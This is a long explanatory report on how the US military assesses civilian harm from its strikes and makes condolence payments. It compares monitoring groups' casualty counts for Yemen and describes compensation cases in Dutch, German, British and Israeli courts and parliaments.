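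*Restitution or Retribution?* deals with the problem of choice more directly by using differences in who got paid that plausibly had nothing to do with the level of violence. It examines US payments to Iraqis whom coalition forces had detained, found innocent and released between 2004 and 2008, and it also finds that payments were associated with fewer attacks. The effect was strongest in Sunni and mixed areas, and for the kinds of attack that residents' tips are most likely to prevent.

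That last finding suggests that the effect depends on contact between troops and residents. A resident who thinks better of the Americans can warn a patrol about a roadside bomb, but in Yemen there was no patrol to warn. Both studies cover a war in which US troops lived among the people they harmed, so they give a commander little reason to pay after an air strike in a place where no soldiers will go.

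Payments can also cause resentment. Gregory cites a former head of client services for the coalition's lawyers in Iraq, who warned that people who saw the military playing favourites might start to dislike Americans. Long queues and unexplained amounts made this more likely. But in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Addresses Iraqis' Losses With Payments*, an Iraqi whose car had been overturned by a US armoured vehicle said he was gratified. "This is something we aren't used to seeing," he said. A military policeman had apologised and told him where to claim, and he received his cash a month after filing.

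### Are the payments worth defending?

The main argument for condolence payments is that they can reach people who have no legal right to compensation, including victims of lawful strikes. They can also arrive while a family is still paying for a funeral or an operation, whereas a court award, even if one were available, would take years.

The most obvious weakness is that the payments are small. A payment of $5,000 is not meant to replace a parent's earnings, and the regulations forbid trying to restore a family to its earlier position. Katharine Adams, whose proposals Gregory summarises, recommended higher limits and a dedicated budget, so that commanders would not have to choose between paying a family and funding a road. CIVIC asked for one uniform system. Section 1213 provided the dedicated budget and common rules, but payments then nearly stopped, so a shortage of money or guidance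 can't have been the main problem after 2020.

Gregory objects to the purpose of condolence payments. The US Army published a guide to money as a "weapons system", and he argues that condolence payments were used this way because they treated bereaved Afghans and Iraqis as a means of winning the war. The regulations support his reading, since they make local support the principal goal. Payments made for strategic reasons can still pay for surgery, but his objection is strongest when those reasons disappear and the payments stop, as happened when the fighting moved to the air.

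Gilbert argues in *The Gift of War* that paying without accepting legal liability may help soldiers escape responsibility. Rich Gross, a retired brigadier general, told Gregory that he would "really strongly push back" on any claim that the military paid people to avoid investigating war crimes. Both could be right, because even a payment made in good faith leaves the question of fault unanswered. Courts are unlikely to answer it either, so the refusal to admit fault hurts families most when the military has already found that it made a mistake. Hartig told The Intercept that he had hoped the new regulations would recognise at least a moral duty in such cases.

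Some programmes also required families to give up legal claims. The State Department's scheme for Iraqis harmed by its security guards made recipients release the US government and its contractors from further claims. The department had approved eight payments totalling $26,000 by the time of GAO's audit. Such a release could matter more now that *Hencely* has reopened some suits against contractors. The Section 1213 regulations do not require a release, so a family that accepts a condolence payment under them keeps whatever claim it has.

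Many families who request payment get no answer. On 29 April 2016 a coalition air strike in Mosul killed Ziad Kallaf Awad, a professor. The strike was aimed at an Islamic State recruiter, who survived. The Pentagon confirmed within three months that the strike had harmed civilians. In June 2022 a legal aid project at the Zomia Center, a research group, requested a payment for Awad's widow, Maha Khalil Ali, and another for Hassan Sultan, who was ten when the strike left him partly paralysed. It later added requests for six families harmed by a second strike in Mosul.

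According to Just Security, some of the eight families would value even a small payment as a symbol, while others mainly want an apology or an explanation. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued an instruction that expressly allows commanders to respond long after an incident. In April 2024, Central Command was still considering the requests. No rule sets a deadline for its decision.

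## How does a military decide that it harmed a civilian?

The US military normally has to accept that it caused the harm before a family can expect a condolence payment, and it usually does so only after a civilian harm assessment. The Pentagon's Instruction 3000.17, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), is slightly looser, though, and lets a commander acknowledge harm or offer help before the review of the strike is finished. But if the assessors decide that no US strike hit the place, or that the dead were fighters, the commander has no grounds for paying.

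### From report to finding

Suppose again that a strike kills a farmer because his lorry looked like a rocket launcher, and that his cousin describes it on Facebook the same evening. Each US regional command must have a civilian harm assessment cell to collect such reports. Units must pass on any sign of civilian casualties, and the cell also considers reports from charities, journalists, social media and the public. Its staff must include people who understand the local language and culture.

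The cell needs to know the date, time and specific place of the incident, whether it may have caused death, injury or damage, and whether a US operation may have been responsible. If the cousin's post leaves any of this out, the cell should try to find it, for instance by contacting him, but only where this is "appropriate and practicable".

Next, the military does an initial review. Reviewers check whether other reports describe the same event, then search the military's operational records for a strike that fits. They should search a wide enough area and period to catch every possible match. If they find none, they can recommend dropping the case. The cousin's report may therefore fail, even if every detail is right, because someone logged the strike in the wrong place.

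If a strike matches, the cell or another unit carries out the assessment. Nobody directly involved in the strike may take part. The assessors consider drone video, intelligence, news reports and witness accounts, but the instruction does not require them to visit the site or speak to a witness.

The assessors then decide whether the operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. Under the instruction, a case meets this test if there is reason to believe that US forces killed or injured civilians and the other information gives no "greater reason" to believe the opposite, so evenly balanced evidence is enough. The assessors do not need video. The farmer's family will probably have the most trouble over whether he was a civilian. The count leaves out people who were taking part in the fighting, so the assessors would have to reject the identification that led to the strike.

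The commander, or someone the commander appoints, approves the assessment's result, sends it back with guidance or gives the case to another unit. The instruction sets no deadline, though commands may set their own. Families who lost only property have less assurance of an assessment, because each regional command decides when a ruined house or shop warrants one.

A command must reopen a case when it receives new information that could change the result. US Africa Command had acknowledged that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent more information, the command re-examined the footage with new methods and interviewed more people. It then accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy, according to the Pentagon's report for 2025. Relatives cannot force a command to do any of this, because the instruction creates no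 right that courts can enforce.

Commands must keep data on every case, including the date, place, weapon, units involved and lessons learned. The minimum list does not include whether software proposed the target, which matters in cases that involve AI. Commands must also publish the status and results of their reviews every quarter, with exceptions for secrecy, privacy and suspected disinformation.

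### What the older files show

The instruction came two years after the New York Times analysed the assessments that Azmat Khan had obtained from the Pentagon. Her lawyers sued in June 2018, and the Pentagon was still releasing records more than three years later, according to *Reporters Committee FOIA litigation fuels Pulitzer Prize-winning New York Times investigation* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2022). The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the newspaper's articles.

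The files cover 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments that the US-led coalition made of strikes in Iraq and Syria. The assessors accepted 216 reports as "credible", about one in six. They rejected more than half of the others because they found either no matching strike in the area or too many possible matches. They closed about a quarter for lack of detail, such as a specific location or a 48-hour period in which the strike might have happened.

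Many of those decisions relied on strike logs that the coalition knew were flawed. Reporters who visited the sites found that many logged coordinates were more than 500 yards from the actual point of impact, and one was about five miles away. One officer wrote in an assessment that the logs "shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

Assessors rejected other reports because they searched carelessly. In April 2017 an Iraqi news outlet reported that more than 30 people had died in Siha, a neighbourhood of Mosul. Assessors dismissed the report a week later because they knew of no such district, although Google Maps showed it under the spelling "Sihah". In another case they found no strike within 17 kilometres of a Syrian village called Sabha, but a second Sabha, almost exactly 17 kilometres away, better matched a resident's account.

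A strike in January 2017 killed 11 people at a family's house in Mosul, where mourners had gathered after the death of a retired colonel. Airwars told the military that the strike had hit a funeral, so the assessors looked for strikes near a cemetery, although Muslims rarely hold funerals at cemeteries. Airwars had attached a video showing the entrance to a house, but the assessors wrote that they could not open the link.

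The reporters found a dozen such location errors in 80 assessments. They had chosen some of those cases for their high reported death tolls, so the error rate may not hold for the rest. Some assessors were thorough. One team investigating a reported strike on a swimming pool used satellite images to find every pool in Raqqa. But the cell usually had only a few officers, who rotated through without standard training and did not have to know Arabic.

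Assessors made a different kind of error when they relied on video. In January 2017, a strike on a supposed Islamic State headquarters in Mosul's Zerai district killed 16 civilians and left the building the fighters actually used untouched. The assessors watched 82 seconds of footage from after the strike, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after the newspaper pursued the case for years. Across all 1,311 files, investigators visited only one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two cases.

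Families of misidentified people are especially likely to lose out under such a system. If a crew mistakes a family's home for a headquarters, assessors who rely on the same intelligence and camera angle may well repeat the mistake. Former Pentagon adviser Lawrence Lewis and a colleague warned in a footnote to a 2018 military study that the military would probably undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground.

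The military often got the toll wrong even in cases it accepted. Journalists or charities had already investigated 37 percent of accepted reports on the ground, and in those cases the military's figures roughly matched theirs. In the other accepted cases that the Times checked, it found a toll nearly double the official one. The newspaper could check only places it could reach, and it left out the wives and children of fighters, so its figures may be low. The largest gap was in Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet where families were sheltering in four houses in July 2016. The military accepted that it might have killed between seven and 24 civilians, but the reporters documented more than 120 deaths.

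The military learned little from the files about why strikes went wrong. Only a quarter of the cases led to any further review, recommendation or recorded lesson. The forms had few spaces for causes, and most of those were blank or redacted. In many cases the unit that carried out the strike also reviewed it. Lewis analysed the files as a group for the 2018 study, but officials cut almost all of his findings from the report.

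Central Command's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that investigators cannot always visit sites in hostile territory and that an honest mistake is not in itself a reason for discipline. He said the strike logs had become more accurate but gave no details.

### Tracking cells and the 2022 action plan

The US military had experience with a better system. In 2008 the NATO force in Afghanistan, which American generals commanded, set up a small cell at its headquarters for civilian harm tracking, which means continually collecting reports of harm and recording what was done about each. In 2011 a larger team replaced the cell, and it also studied the causes of harm and advised commanders. Having a single record let staff see which kinds of incident recurred, such as air strikes on houses and shootings at checkpoints.

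By the UN mission's count, international and Afghan government forces killed 828 civilians in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though the fighting was getting heavier. The tracking cell does not explain all of the decline. General Stanley McChrystal took command in 2009 and made protecting civilians a paramount objective, as Garamone recalls in *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*. That July he restricted air strikes on houses, which would have saved lives even without the cell. But tracking let commanders see whether such orders worked.

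In January 2022, about six weeks after the Times published its first articles, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new approach. The Pentagon's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* followed in August. It created the assessment cells and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a central office that analyses harm, trains staff and supports commands during operations. It added teams to advise commanders about civilian life around a target, and called for "red teaming", in which staff challenge the case for a strike.

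Red teams might prevent strikes like one in Mosul in 2016, when the military planned to bomb a suspected chemical weapons plant. Surveillance video showed ten children playing nearby, and analysts decided they were only passing through. A representative of the US aid agency objected that the children probably lived there, since parents in a war zone would not let them wander far. Military officials overruled her, and the strike killed 21 members of an extended family at dinner. A red team would have to raise such objections, though a commander could still overrule it.

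By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the action plan's 166 posts, according to CIVIC (2024). The instruction had by then turned much of the plan into standing rules, some of which address faults in the older files. People involved in a strike may no longer assess it, each assessment should record lessons, and staff should stop calling reports "credible" or "non-credible". The rules still allow reviewers to drop a case when they find no matching strike, so an inaccurate log can lead them to dismiss a true report.

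Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, reportedly shrank the Center of Excellence, an office working to reduce civilian harm (Associated Press, 2026). He could not abolish it on his own authority because Congress had written it into law in December 2022.

The rules remained in place. In July 2026 the Pentagon's policy office still listed the instruction and the action plan on its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* page, and the Pentagon describes the same procedures in its report for 2025. Neither source shows how many people remain to carry them out.

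### The findings for 2025

The Pentagon accepted that its forces had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. A strike on the capital, Sanaa, killed five people and injured 25. One on the port of Ras Isa killed 80 and injured 171. The third hit a migrant detention centre in Saada, according to Responsible Statecraft.

The military's official report to Congress gives two death tolls for Saada that differ by 21. Its table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, while the text below lists 47 killed and 68 injured. The table is almost certainly right, because only its figures add up to the report's totals and Houthi authorities also announced 68 deaths at the time.

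For all three strikes, the Pentagon wrote that it had a significant amount of reliable information but had made no site visits and interviewed no witnesses, because the area was contested. American investigators could hardly have visited Saada. But Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni group, sent its own team to several strike sites and carried out 59 interviews. It also collected weapon fragments and death certificates, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The military could have asked for this material or telephoned survivors. In the same Pentagon report, the military accepted eight deaths from a 2018 raid in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, after conducting interviews and visiting the site.

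In February 2026, Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, all reported by non-governmental organisations, and Africa Command had three open cases. US Southern Command, which runs the boat strikes, found no civilian casualties in 2025, but its count leaves out everyone killed on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo, the Trinidadian men whose relatives are suing in Boston, died in a boat strike that October. The military does not count their deaths as civilian casualties, so it would have no reason to consider a condolence payment.

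Monitoring groups mostly count more deaths in Yemen. Mwatana published its findings in *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) with Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. The Yemen Data Project has recorded air raids in Yemen since 2015. Middle East Eye reported Airwars' count, and Yeni Yemen's *International Report* gives the count from ACLED, which records political violence worldwide. The figures below cover the US campaign from mid-March to early May 2025.

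| Who counted | Civilians killed | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | 153 | 243 injured, from three strikes |
| Mwatana | 208 | 341 injured |
| Airwars | At least 224 | Almost as many as in the previous 23 years of US action in Yemen |
| Yemen Data Project | At least 238 | 467 injured, from 339 strikes |
| ACLED | 131 | 384 Houthi fighters also killed, from 461 strikes |

The Yemen Data Project counts 84 deaths at Ras Isa, the worst strike of the campaign, and the Pentagon counts 80. Most of the gap between their totals comes from the campaign's hundreds of other strikes, for which the Pentagon has not yet accepted any civilian deaths. The gap could shrink if the Pentagon accepts some of the 15 open reports.

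A monitor's count can be lower than the military's. ACLED's figure, for example, is lower than the number of deaths the Pentagon accepts at Ras Isa and Saada alone. ACLED generally uses the most cautious estimate when reports conflict, and groups may also classify the same dead person differently.

The gap was proportionally wider a year earlier. The Pentagon acknowledged killing two civilians and injuring two worldwide in 2024, according to Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026). Those numbers match Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death and the accident at the weapons range in Syria, which leaves no acknowledged casualties in Yemen. Mwatana counted five civilian deaths in the US campaign there that ended in January 2025, and the Yemen Data Project counted 21.

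The Pentagon attributes such differences to methods and access. In its report for 2025, it says that some organisations interview people on the ground while others rely heavily on the media, and that such information can be incomplete or wrong. Its own assessors can also use intelligence and operational plans that outsiders don't see. This is a fair argument about who fired, since a resident of Sanaa cannot always tell an American missile from an Israeli one. It is much weaker on the number of dead, because the older assessments did so badly when nobody had visited the site. The military's advantage in knowing where it fired also depends on accurate logs.

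### How monitoring groups count

Airwars, which is based in Britain, supplied most of the reports in the Times's files. It is not neutral, because it also campaigns for affected communities (Karlshoej-Pedersen 2025, *Tracking civilian harm from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas*). But it publishes its sources, so others can check its work.

Airwars researchers search local media and social media, mainly in the local language, for claims that a particular strike harmed civilians. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), written for the war in Gaza, explains that they combine all accounts of the same event into one incident and locate it as precisely as they can. They include sources of every political leaning. They give each incident a minimum and a maximum number of dead and injured, which they revise when new information appears.

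Airwars then grades the evidence. An incident is "confirmed" if a military accepts responsibility, and "fair" if two or more credible sources report the harm and that military was probably or certainly active nearby. "Weak" usually means a single source. "Contested" means that sources blame different sides, and "discounted" means that later evidence suggests the claim was wrong, for instance because the dead turned out to be fighters. Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* estimates that American strikes have killed 443 to 642 civilians there since 2009, counting only confirmed and fair incidents that the US military has declared or that sources attribute to it.

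This method can overcount. Airwars assumes that a dead person was a civilian unless a source says otherwise, so it may include fighters whose families or commanders don't disclose their role. When sources disagree about someone's status, the minimum stays at zero, so the lower figure is safer. Two sources can also look independent when one has copied the other. In Gaza, Airwars relaxed its attribution rule because local reporters rarely name Israel as the attacker, so an incident can be rated "fair" when only one source names a military. That is reasonable where one side carries out nearly all the air strikes, but it would be risky in Yemen, where Britain and Israel also bombed the Houthis in 2025.

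Armed groups also supply some of the evidence, and they have reasons to exaggerate. But the video of the Mosul funeral strike, which came from an Islamic State news agency, was accurate, so assessors who discard such sources will lose true reports.

The method can also miss people. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* warns that a low count in a short, intense campaign may only mean that nobody could measure the harm yet. The problem is worst where people have no internet access and journalists don't visit. After the Taliban took power in 2021, Times reporters visited 15 households in Barang, a farming hamlet in southern Afghanistan. On average, each had lost five civilian relatives in the war, most of them to air strikes. The Pentagon's press releases had mentioned none of these incidents, and UN tallies included few of them. The families had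 no death certificates, so the reporters checked the names on the gravestones.

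## What have courts and governments outside the United States paid?

In November 2022 a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable for bombing an Afghan home fifteen years earlier. The state lost because it could not show why its forces had treated the house as a military target. The judges required the Dutch military to prove its account of the strike, whereas an American commander deciding on a condolence payment relies on the U.S. military's own account.

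Dutch law does not generally bar claims arising from combat. Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code makes it a tort to break a legal duty, and the courts include the state's duties under international law. Foreigners can sue, even over operations abroad. Courts do not award damages for the general harm of a war, so each claimant has to identify a specific violation.

### The house in the Chora valley

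In June 2007 the Taliban attacked the Chora valley in Uruzgan, the southern Afghan province where the Netherlands led the NATO force. By the evening of 16 June they had pushed the international troops back to an area of about four square kilometres. The commander decided to stay and fight, and he asked for air strikes on targets his troops had identified earlier, including some they could no longer see. Overnight, F-16s bombed six or seven residential compounds. One of them, which the military called quala 4131, was home to four families, and 18 people died there.

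The Dutch government, the UN mission, Afghanistan's human rights commission and NATO all concluded that the Dutch forces had followed the law of war, so Dutch prosecutors did not investigate further. Survivors and relatives then brought a civil suit.

According to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims of 2007 Afghanistan Attack*, troops had reported enemy fighters in the compound about 20 hours before the bombing. Around noon they took fire from roughly its direction. The last two contacts that day were about 800 metres west of the compound and 400 metres east of it. The state conceded that this evidence was not enough to justify the attack, but argued that the military must have had newer, unrecorded intelligence.

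The judges did not accept this. The state claimed only that the intelligence must have existed, not that it had lost the intelligence or had to keep it secret. The pilot had positively identified the target, which confirmed that he was aiming at the right building but did not show that fighters were still inside.

Under the court's rule, if a claimant says that a place was civilian, the state must show on what basis a "reasonable commander" could have decided otherwise. If many hours pass between identifying a target and bombing it, the military must check the target again. The court did not find that the compound was civilian, and it stressed that its judgment had no bearing on criminal guilt. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the compound was not a military target, which was probably impossible after 15 years.

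Some Dutch soldiers objected that the judges had used hindsight and did not understand the pressure of battle. Marten Zwanenburg, a specialist in military law, pointed out that the ruling puts a heavy burden on the state to record and preserve information in wartime. That concern is fair for a valley where troops were close to being overrun, but weaker for a planned air strike, because planners must compile a target file before the aircraft takes off. If the burden lay with the families, they would have to prove what the military knew without any of its records.

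The government did not appeal, and in February 2023 it agreed to pay damages. The families had sued even though it paid $10,000 ex gratia after the battle. Awards in other Dutch cases have been modest. After a 2011 judgment, widows of men whom Dutch soldiers had executed in the Indonesian village of Rawagede in 1947 received €20,000 each. Relatives of some of the men killed after Dutch peacekeepers sent them away from their base at Srebrenica, in Bosnia, in 1995 could claim €10,000 or €15,000. The Dutch Supreme Court had held the state 10 percent responsible for those deaths.

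### Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and killed people as far as a kilometre away. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, counts at least 85 dead, and the Dutch government counts at least 70 civilians killed. The blast destroyed or damaged more than 6,000 homes and 1,200 shops. The Dutch public learned only in 2019, from journalists, that its air force was responsible.

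The Dutch government has paid the community in Hawija but no individual victims. In 2020 it decided to fund reconstruction, and it completed two projects worth nearly €4.5 million in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 an independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager criticised the defence ministry, which then promised about €10 million more. In January 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in Hawija.

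Survivors sued for individual compensation. At a hearing in October 2023, their lawyers argued that the Dutch could have known that bombing the factory might set off a huge second explosion in an area where many displaced people were living. The state replied that planners had studied daily life around the site and expected damage to only one neighbouring building. But according to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state said it could not produce most of the supporting files because they were classified and belonged to the United States.

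According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, the court told the state in an interim judgment on 17 January 2024 to explain itself further and provide documents. It left other judges to decide whether the state could withhold some of them. PAX warned that the final ruling might therefore be based on incomplete information. The suit was still pending at the end of August 2026.

Parliament debated individual compensation for Hawija on 25 June 2026. Two of the governing parties, D66 and the CDA, were open to individual payments, while the defence minister's own party, the VVD, opposed them, according to *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (Dagelijksestandaard.nl, 2026). Five days later parliament adopted a motion led by the MP Kati Piri. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Piri c.s.*, Piri, Dobbe and Van Baarle (2026) asked the government to study limited payments for well-documented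 victims and to report back within six months. They noted that a foundation called Ashor had collected certified death certificates dated 3 June 2015, and that an office in Kirkuk already assessed such claims.

On 13 July the new defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, refused to carry out the motion. Her letter, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie motie lid Piri (PRO), juni 2026* (2026), argues that because the attack was lawful, the state is responsible for the consequences but not liable for them. She feared that paying individuals would create an expectation of payment after every lawful strike. She also thought that, so many years later, it would be almost impossible to find out who had suffered what damage and to exclude Islamic State sympathisers, as an earlier motion required. Paying only those with good documents would treat the others unequally.

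The practical objections are weak. When MPs from seven parties pressed the minister on them, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026) acknowledged on 31 August that they were not decisive and that the ministry had never examined individual victims' files. The MPs also asked whether it was really hard to establish that Abdullah Rashid Saleh's five dead children had not been sympathisers, but she declined to comment on individual cases. The government caused some of the delay itself by keeping silent for four years. Paying nobody because some victims lack documents hurts those with death certificates and doesn't help the rest. She does not object to the cost, which would be €1.7 million even at €20,000 for each of the 85 dead.

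Her worry about precedent is more serious. In *Motie van de leden Diederik van Dijk en Peter de Groot* (2026), two other MPs opposed individual payments until the government had explained how it would keep them from becoming a general norm. But the Netherlands paid individuals in Afghanistan for years without accepting liability. The minister answers that Afghanistan was a reconstruction mission, whereas the campaign in Iraq was meant to defeat Islamic State. On that view, whether a family is paid depends on what the mission needed from the local population, much as under the American rules.

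### The wrong building in Mosul

The Netherlands has offered money to individuals after two other strikes in Iraq. In September 2015 it bombed a house in Mosul that the coalition had wrongly identified as an Islamic State headquarters. The attack badly injured Basim Razzo and killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. He refused the US military's offer of $15,000. In 2020 the Dutch government voluntarily paid him, reportedly about $1 million.

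The second strike, on 22 March 2016, hit housing at the University of Mosul and killed two men, four women and a child. American intelligence had indicated that Islamic State members and their families were staying there. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm in Modern Conflict*, the Americans had last updated that intelligence seven weeks before the attack. When the strike came, the fighters had apparently gone, and two families were moving out of the building to escape nearby bombing. Seven weeks was within the coalition's limit, which is still secret.

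The families waited ten years for an answer. Airwars reported the deaths to the US military in 2017, but Central Command classed the report as "non-credible" for lack of information, so the coalition never passed it to the Netherlands. Dutch journalists published the story in 2023, and the families held the state liable that year, according to their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira. Ministry staff inspected the site in Mosul and interviewed witnesses and relatives. On 25 March 2026 the ministry sent the families its findings, an apology and an offer of compensation.

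The minister explained in a July letter why these families qualified and those in Hawija did not. The buildings in Mosul turned out not to be legitimate military targets, whereas the factory in Hawija was one. The Netherlands has offered individuals in Iraq money for misidentification but not for incidental harm, though neither necessarily breaks the law of war. This distinction is easier to defend than one based on local goodwill, because a state that kills people it had no reason to attack has more to apologise for. But it would exclude the Hawija victims even if planners had carelessly underestimated the blast, and their lawsuit depends on whether planners did so.

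The ministry also refused to compensate two people who suffered burns while trying to rescue relatives from the building in Mosul. It said it could not verify their injuries and that its weapons had not caused them directly. Just Security objects that the Netherlands has signed a declaration on explosive weapons that commits armed forces to take indirect harm into account.

### Who owes what when allies share a strike?

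In the 2016 Mosul strike, the United States supplied the target and estimated the risk to civilians, and the Netherlands dropped the bomb. Each country could argue that it had acted lawfully, the Dutch because they had reasonably trusted an ally's intelligence, and the Americans because they had not carried out the attack or knowingly helped anyone else to commit a wrong. If both arguments succeed, nobody owes the families reparation, even though somebody made a mistake that checking the building again might have revealed.

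The American argument has a weakness, because the duty to take precautions also binds planners, and Central Command planned this attack. But the foreign-country exception would keep the families from litigating this in an American court. Central Command could perhaps offer them a condolence payment under Section 1213, but it still rates the report "non-credible" despite the evidence the Dutch have published.

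So in practice the families could turn only to the Netherlands. If the *Chora* rule applies to coalition strikes, a Dutch court has to decide whether to excuse the state when it says that an ally holds the proof. Doing so would let any coalition member escape the burden of proof by leaving the intelligence to someone else, but otherwise the Netherlands would have to pay for errors it had little chance of detecting. Making the Netherlands pay seems fairer, because the Dutch government can insist on seeing the evidence before its pilots take off, and the people they bomb cannot. It might, however, lead a small ally to turn down some missions.

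The Dutch ministry has already changed its procedures, promising to tell parliament at the start of a mission what intelligence it can obtain and to involve legal and intelligence experts in every strike. Its investigators also recommended that coalition partners tell the Netherlands at once about any report of civilian harm from Dutch weapons. The same problem would be harder to solve if an ally's software produced the target list, because the pilot's government might be unable to examine either the intelligence or the program.

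### A portal for claims

In 2025 the Netherlands adopted a policy on civilian harm for its future operations, which includes an online portal where civilians can report harm and ask for redress. Many victims of American strikes, by contrast, do not know where to send a claim.

A claims portal does not entitle anyone to payment. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026) says that the ministry follows a coalition's compensation policy where there is one and otherwise decides case by case. The people who most need a portal may also be unable to use it. Islamic State controlled Hawija in 2015, and anyone contacting a Western defence ministry from there would have risked their life. The families in Mosul could not have known for seven years that the jets were Dutch. A national portal will work in a coalition only if the partners disclose who bombed what or forward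 misdirected claims to one another.

*Motie van het lid Piri c.s.* (2026) goes further and asks for a fund for civilian victims of Dutch force, with clear criteria for individual payments.

### Kunduz and the German courts

In September 2009 the Taliban hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck in the Kunduz river in northern Afghanistan. Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander in the area, saw many people around them on an aircraft's infrared video. An informant told his staff by phone that everyone at the tankers was an insurgent. The American pilots asked whether they should first fly low to scatter the crowd. Klein said no and ordered them to bomb. About a hundred people died, many of them villagers who had come to collect free fuel.

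In the 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, a German officer chose the target and American jets dropped the bombs. Germany, not the United States, paid $5,000 to each of roughly 90 families in 2010. It described the money as humanitarian help and accepted no liability.

Abdul Hanan, who had lost two young sons, sued Germany for €40,000, and Qureisha Rauf, a widow with six children, sued for €50,000. A court in Bonn watched the video and dismissed their claims in 2013. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, rejected their final appeal in October 2016. It held that the law making the state liable for its officials' wrongs does not cover combat missions abroad unless parliament extends it to them. It also held that Klein had breached no duty, because he had used the information available to him and had no reason to think civilians were there. The judges added that any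 claim to compensation under international law belonged to Afghanistan.

In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed that international law gave the two parents no claim of their own. It doubted that military missions should be excluded from the liability law altogether, but did not need to settle the point because Klein had breached no duty. A future claimant with better evidence of negligence therefore has a small chance of succeeding. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the strike adequately. It could not rule on whether the strike was lawful because Hanan had complained only about the investigation.

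An earlier German case shows how hard it is to sue an ally that took part indirectly, and how secrecy between allies can protect a government from liability. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a bridge in the Serbian town of Varvarin and killed ten civilians. No German aircraft dropped the bombs, but the victims argued that Germany had supported the operation and could have objected to the target. They lost in every court, partly because the alliance shared information only with those who needed it, and nobody had shown that German officers knew the details of the attack.

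### British claims offices and courts

Britain has paid about £32 million in some 6,600 cases arising from its operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, or roughly £4,800 a case. Most claimants received less, because much larger settlements of lawsuits in Britain raise the average. Over the same two wars, British courts martial convicted six service members of offences against local people.

Claims offices in the two countries handled most cases. They could pay when the Ministry of Defence would have been liable under English law, so a claimant normally had to show negligence or some other wrong. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, obtained the records for Afghanistan and found that the ministry had paid £688,000 for 289 civilian deaths, or £2,380 on average. One family received £104.17 for a death and damaged property in Helmand. These sums resemble American condolence payments, even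 though the British offices were supposed to apply liability law.

Lawsuits against Britain's Ministry of Defence led to larger payments, mainly for mistreatment in detention. In 2008 the ministry agreed to pay £2.83 million to the family of Baha Mousa, a hotel worker whom British soldiers had beaten to death in Basra, and to nine other men. In *Alseran v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the High Court awarded four former detainees between £10,600 and £33,300 each. The ministry later settled more than 400 similar cases.

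The *Alseran* judgment also matters for strikes. The government can normally resist a tort claim over military action abroad by invoking Crown act of state, a doctrine that protects some acts of foreign policy. The judge held that the doctrine does not protect conduct that breaks the law of war. A family whose relative was killed because of a careless misidentification could try to use this ruling, but if the mistake was reasonable, the doctrine would probably defeat the claim.

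Human rights law offers the family less. The Court of Appeal held in 2016 that the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect a person abroad simply because British troops shoot at them. That reasoning would also exclude most people killed from the air. The Overseas Operations Act of 2021 now stops judges from allowing most injury and human rights claims after six years, with some allowance for people who learn later who harmed them.

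Britain's air campaign against Islamic State has produced almost no claims. The government has long accepted responsibility for only one civilian death in the campaign. Just Security reports that the Ministry of Defence recently said it had no procedures for tracking or investigating civilian harm because it had seen no evidence of civilian harm. The Dutch defence ministry also saw no evidence of harm in Mosul until journalists and investigators looked for it.

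### Israel's bar on claims

Palestinians can in principle sue Israel in its own courts, and for decades many did so successfully. A 1952 law exempts the state from liability for acts of combat, but judges used to interpret the exemption narrowly. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that soldiers chasing suspects in a West Bank village were not necessarily in combat and that the state could be liable for the shooting of a bystander.

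Parliament responded the same year by extending the definition of combat to acts against terrorism in dangerous circumstances, requiring claimants to give notice within 60 days, and cutting the time limit for suing to two years. It also removed rules that sometimes made the state disprove negligence. In 2005 it tried to bar nearly all claims from areas that the defence minister declared to be conflict zones. The Supreme Court struck this down in 2006 because it exempted the state even from wrongs unrelated to combat.

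In 2012 Israel's parliament widened the definition of combat again, so that a court could classify an operation as combat because of its purpose or location, even if the soldiers were in no danger. It also barred claims by residents of any territory that the government declared to be enemy territory. In 2014 the government declared Gaza enemy territory, effective from July of that year. This bar depends on where the victim lives, so a Gazan cannot escape it by showing that a shooting had nothing to do with combat.

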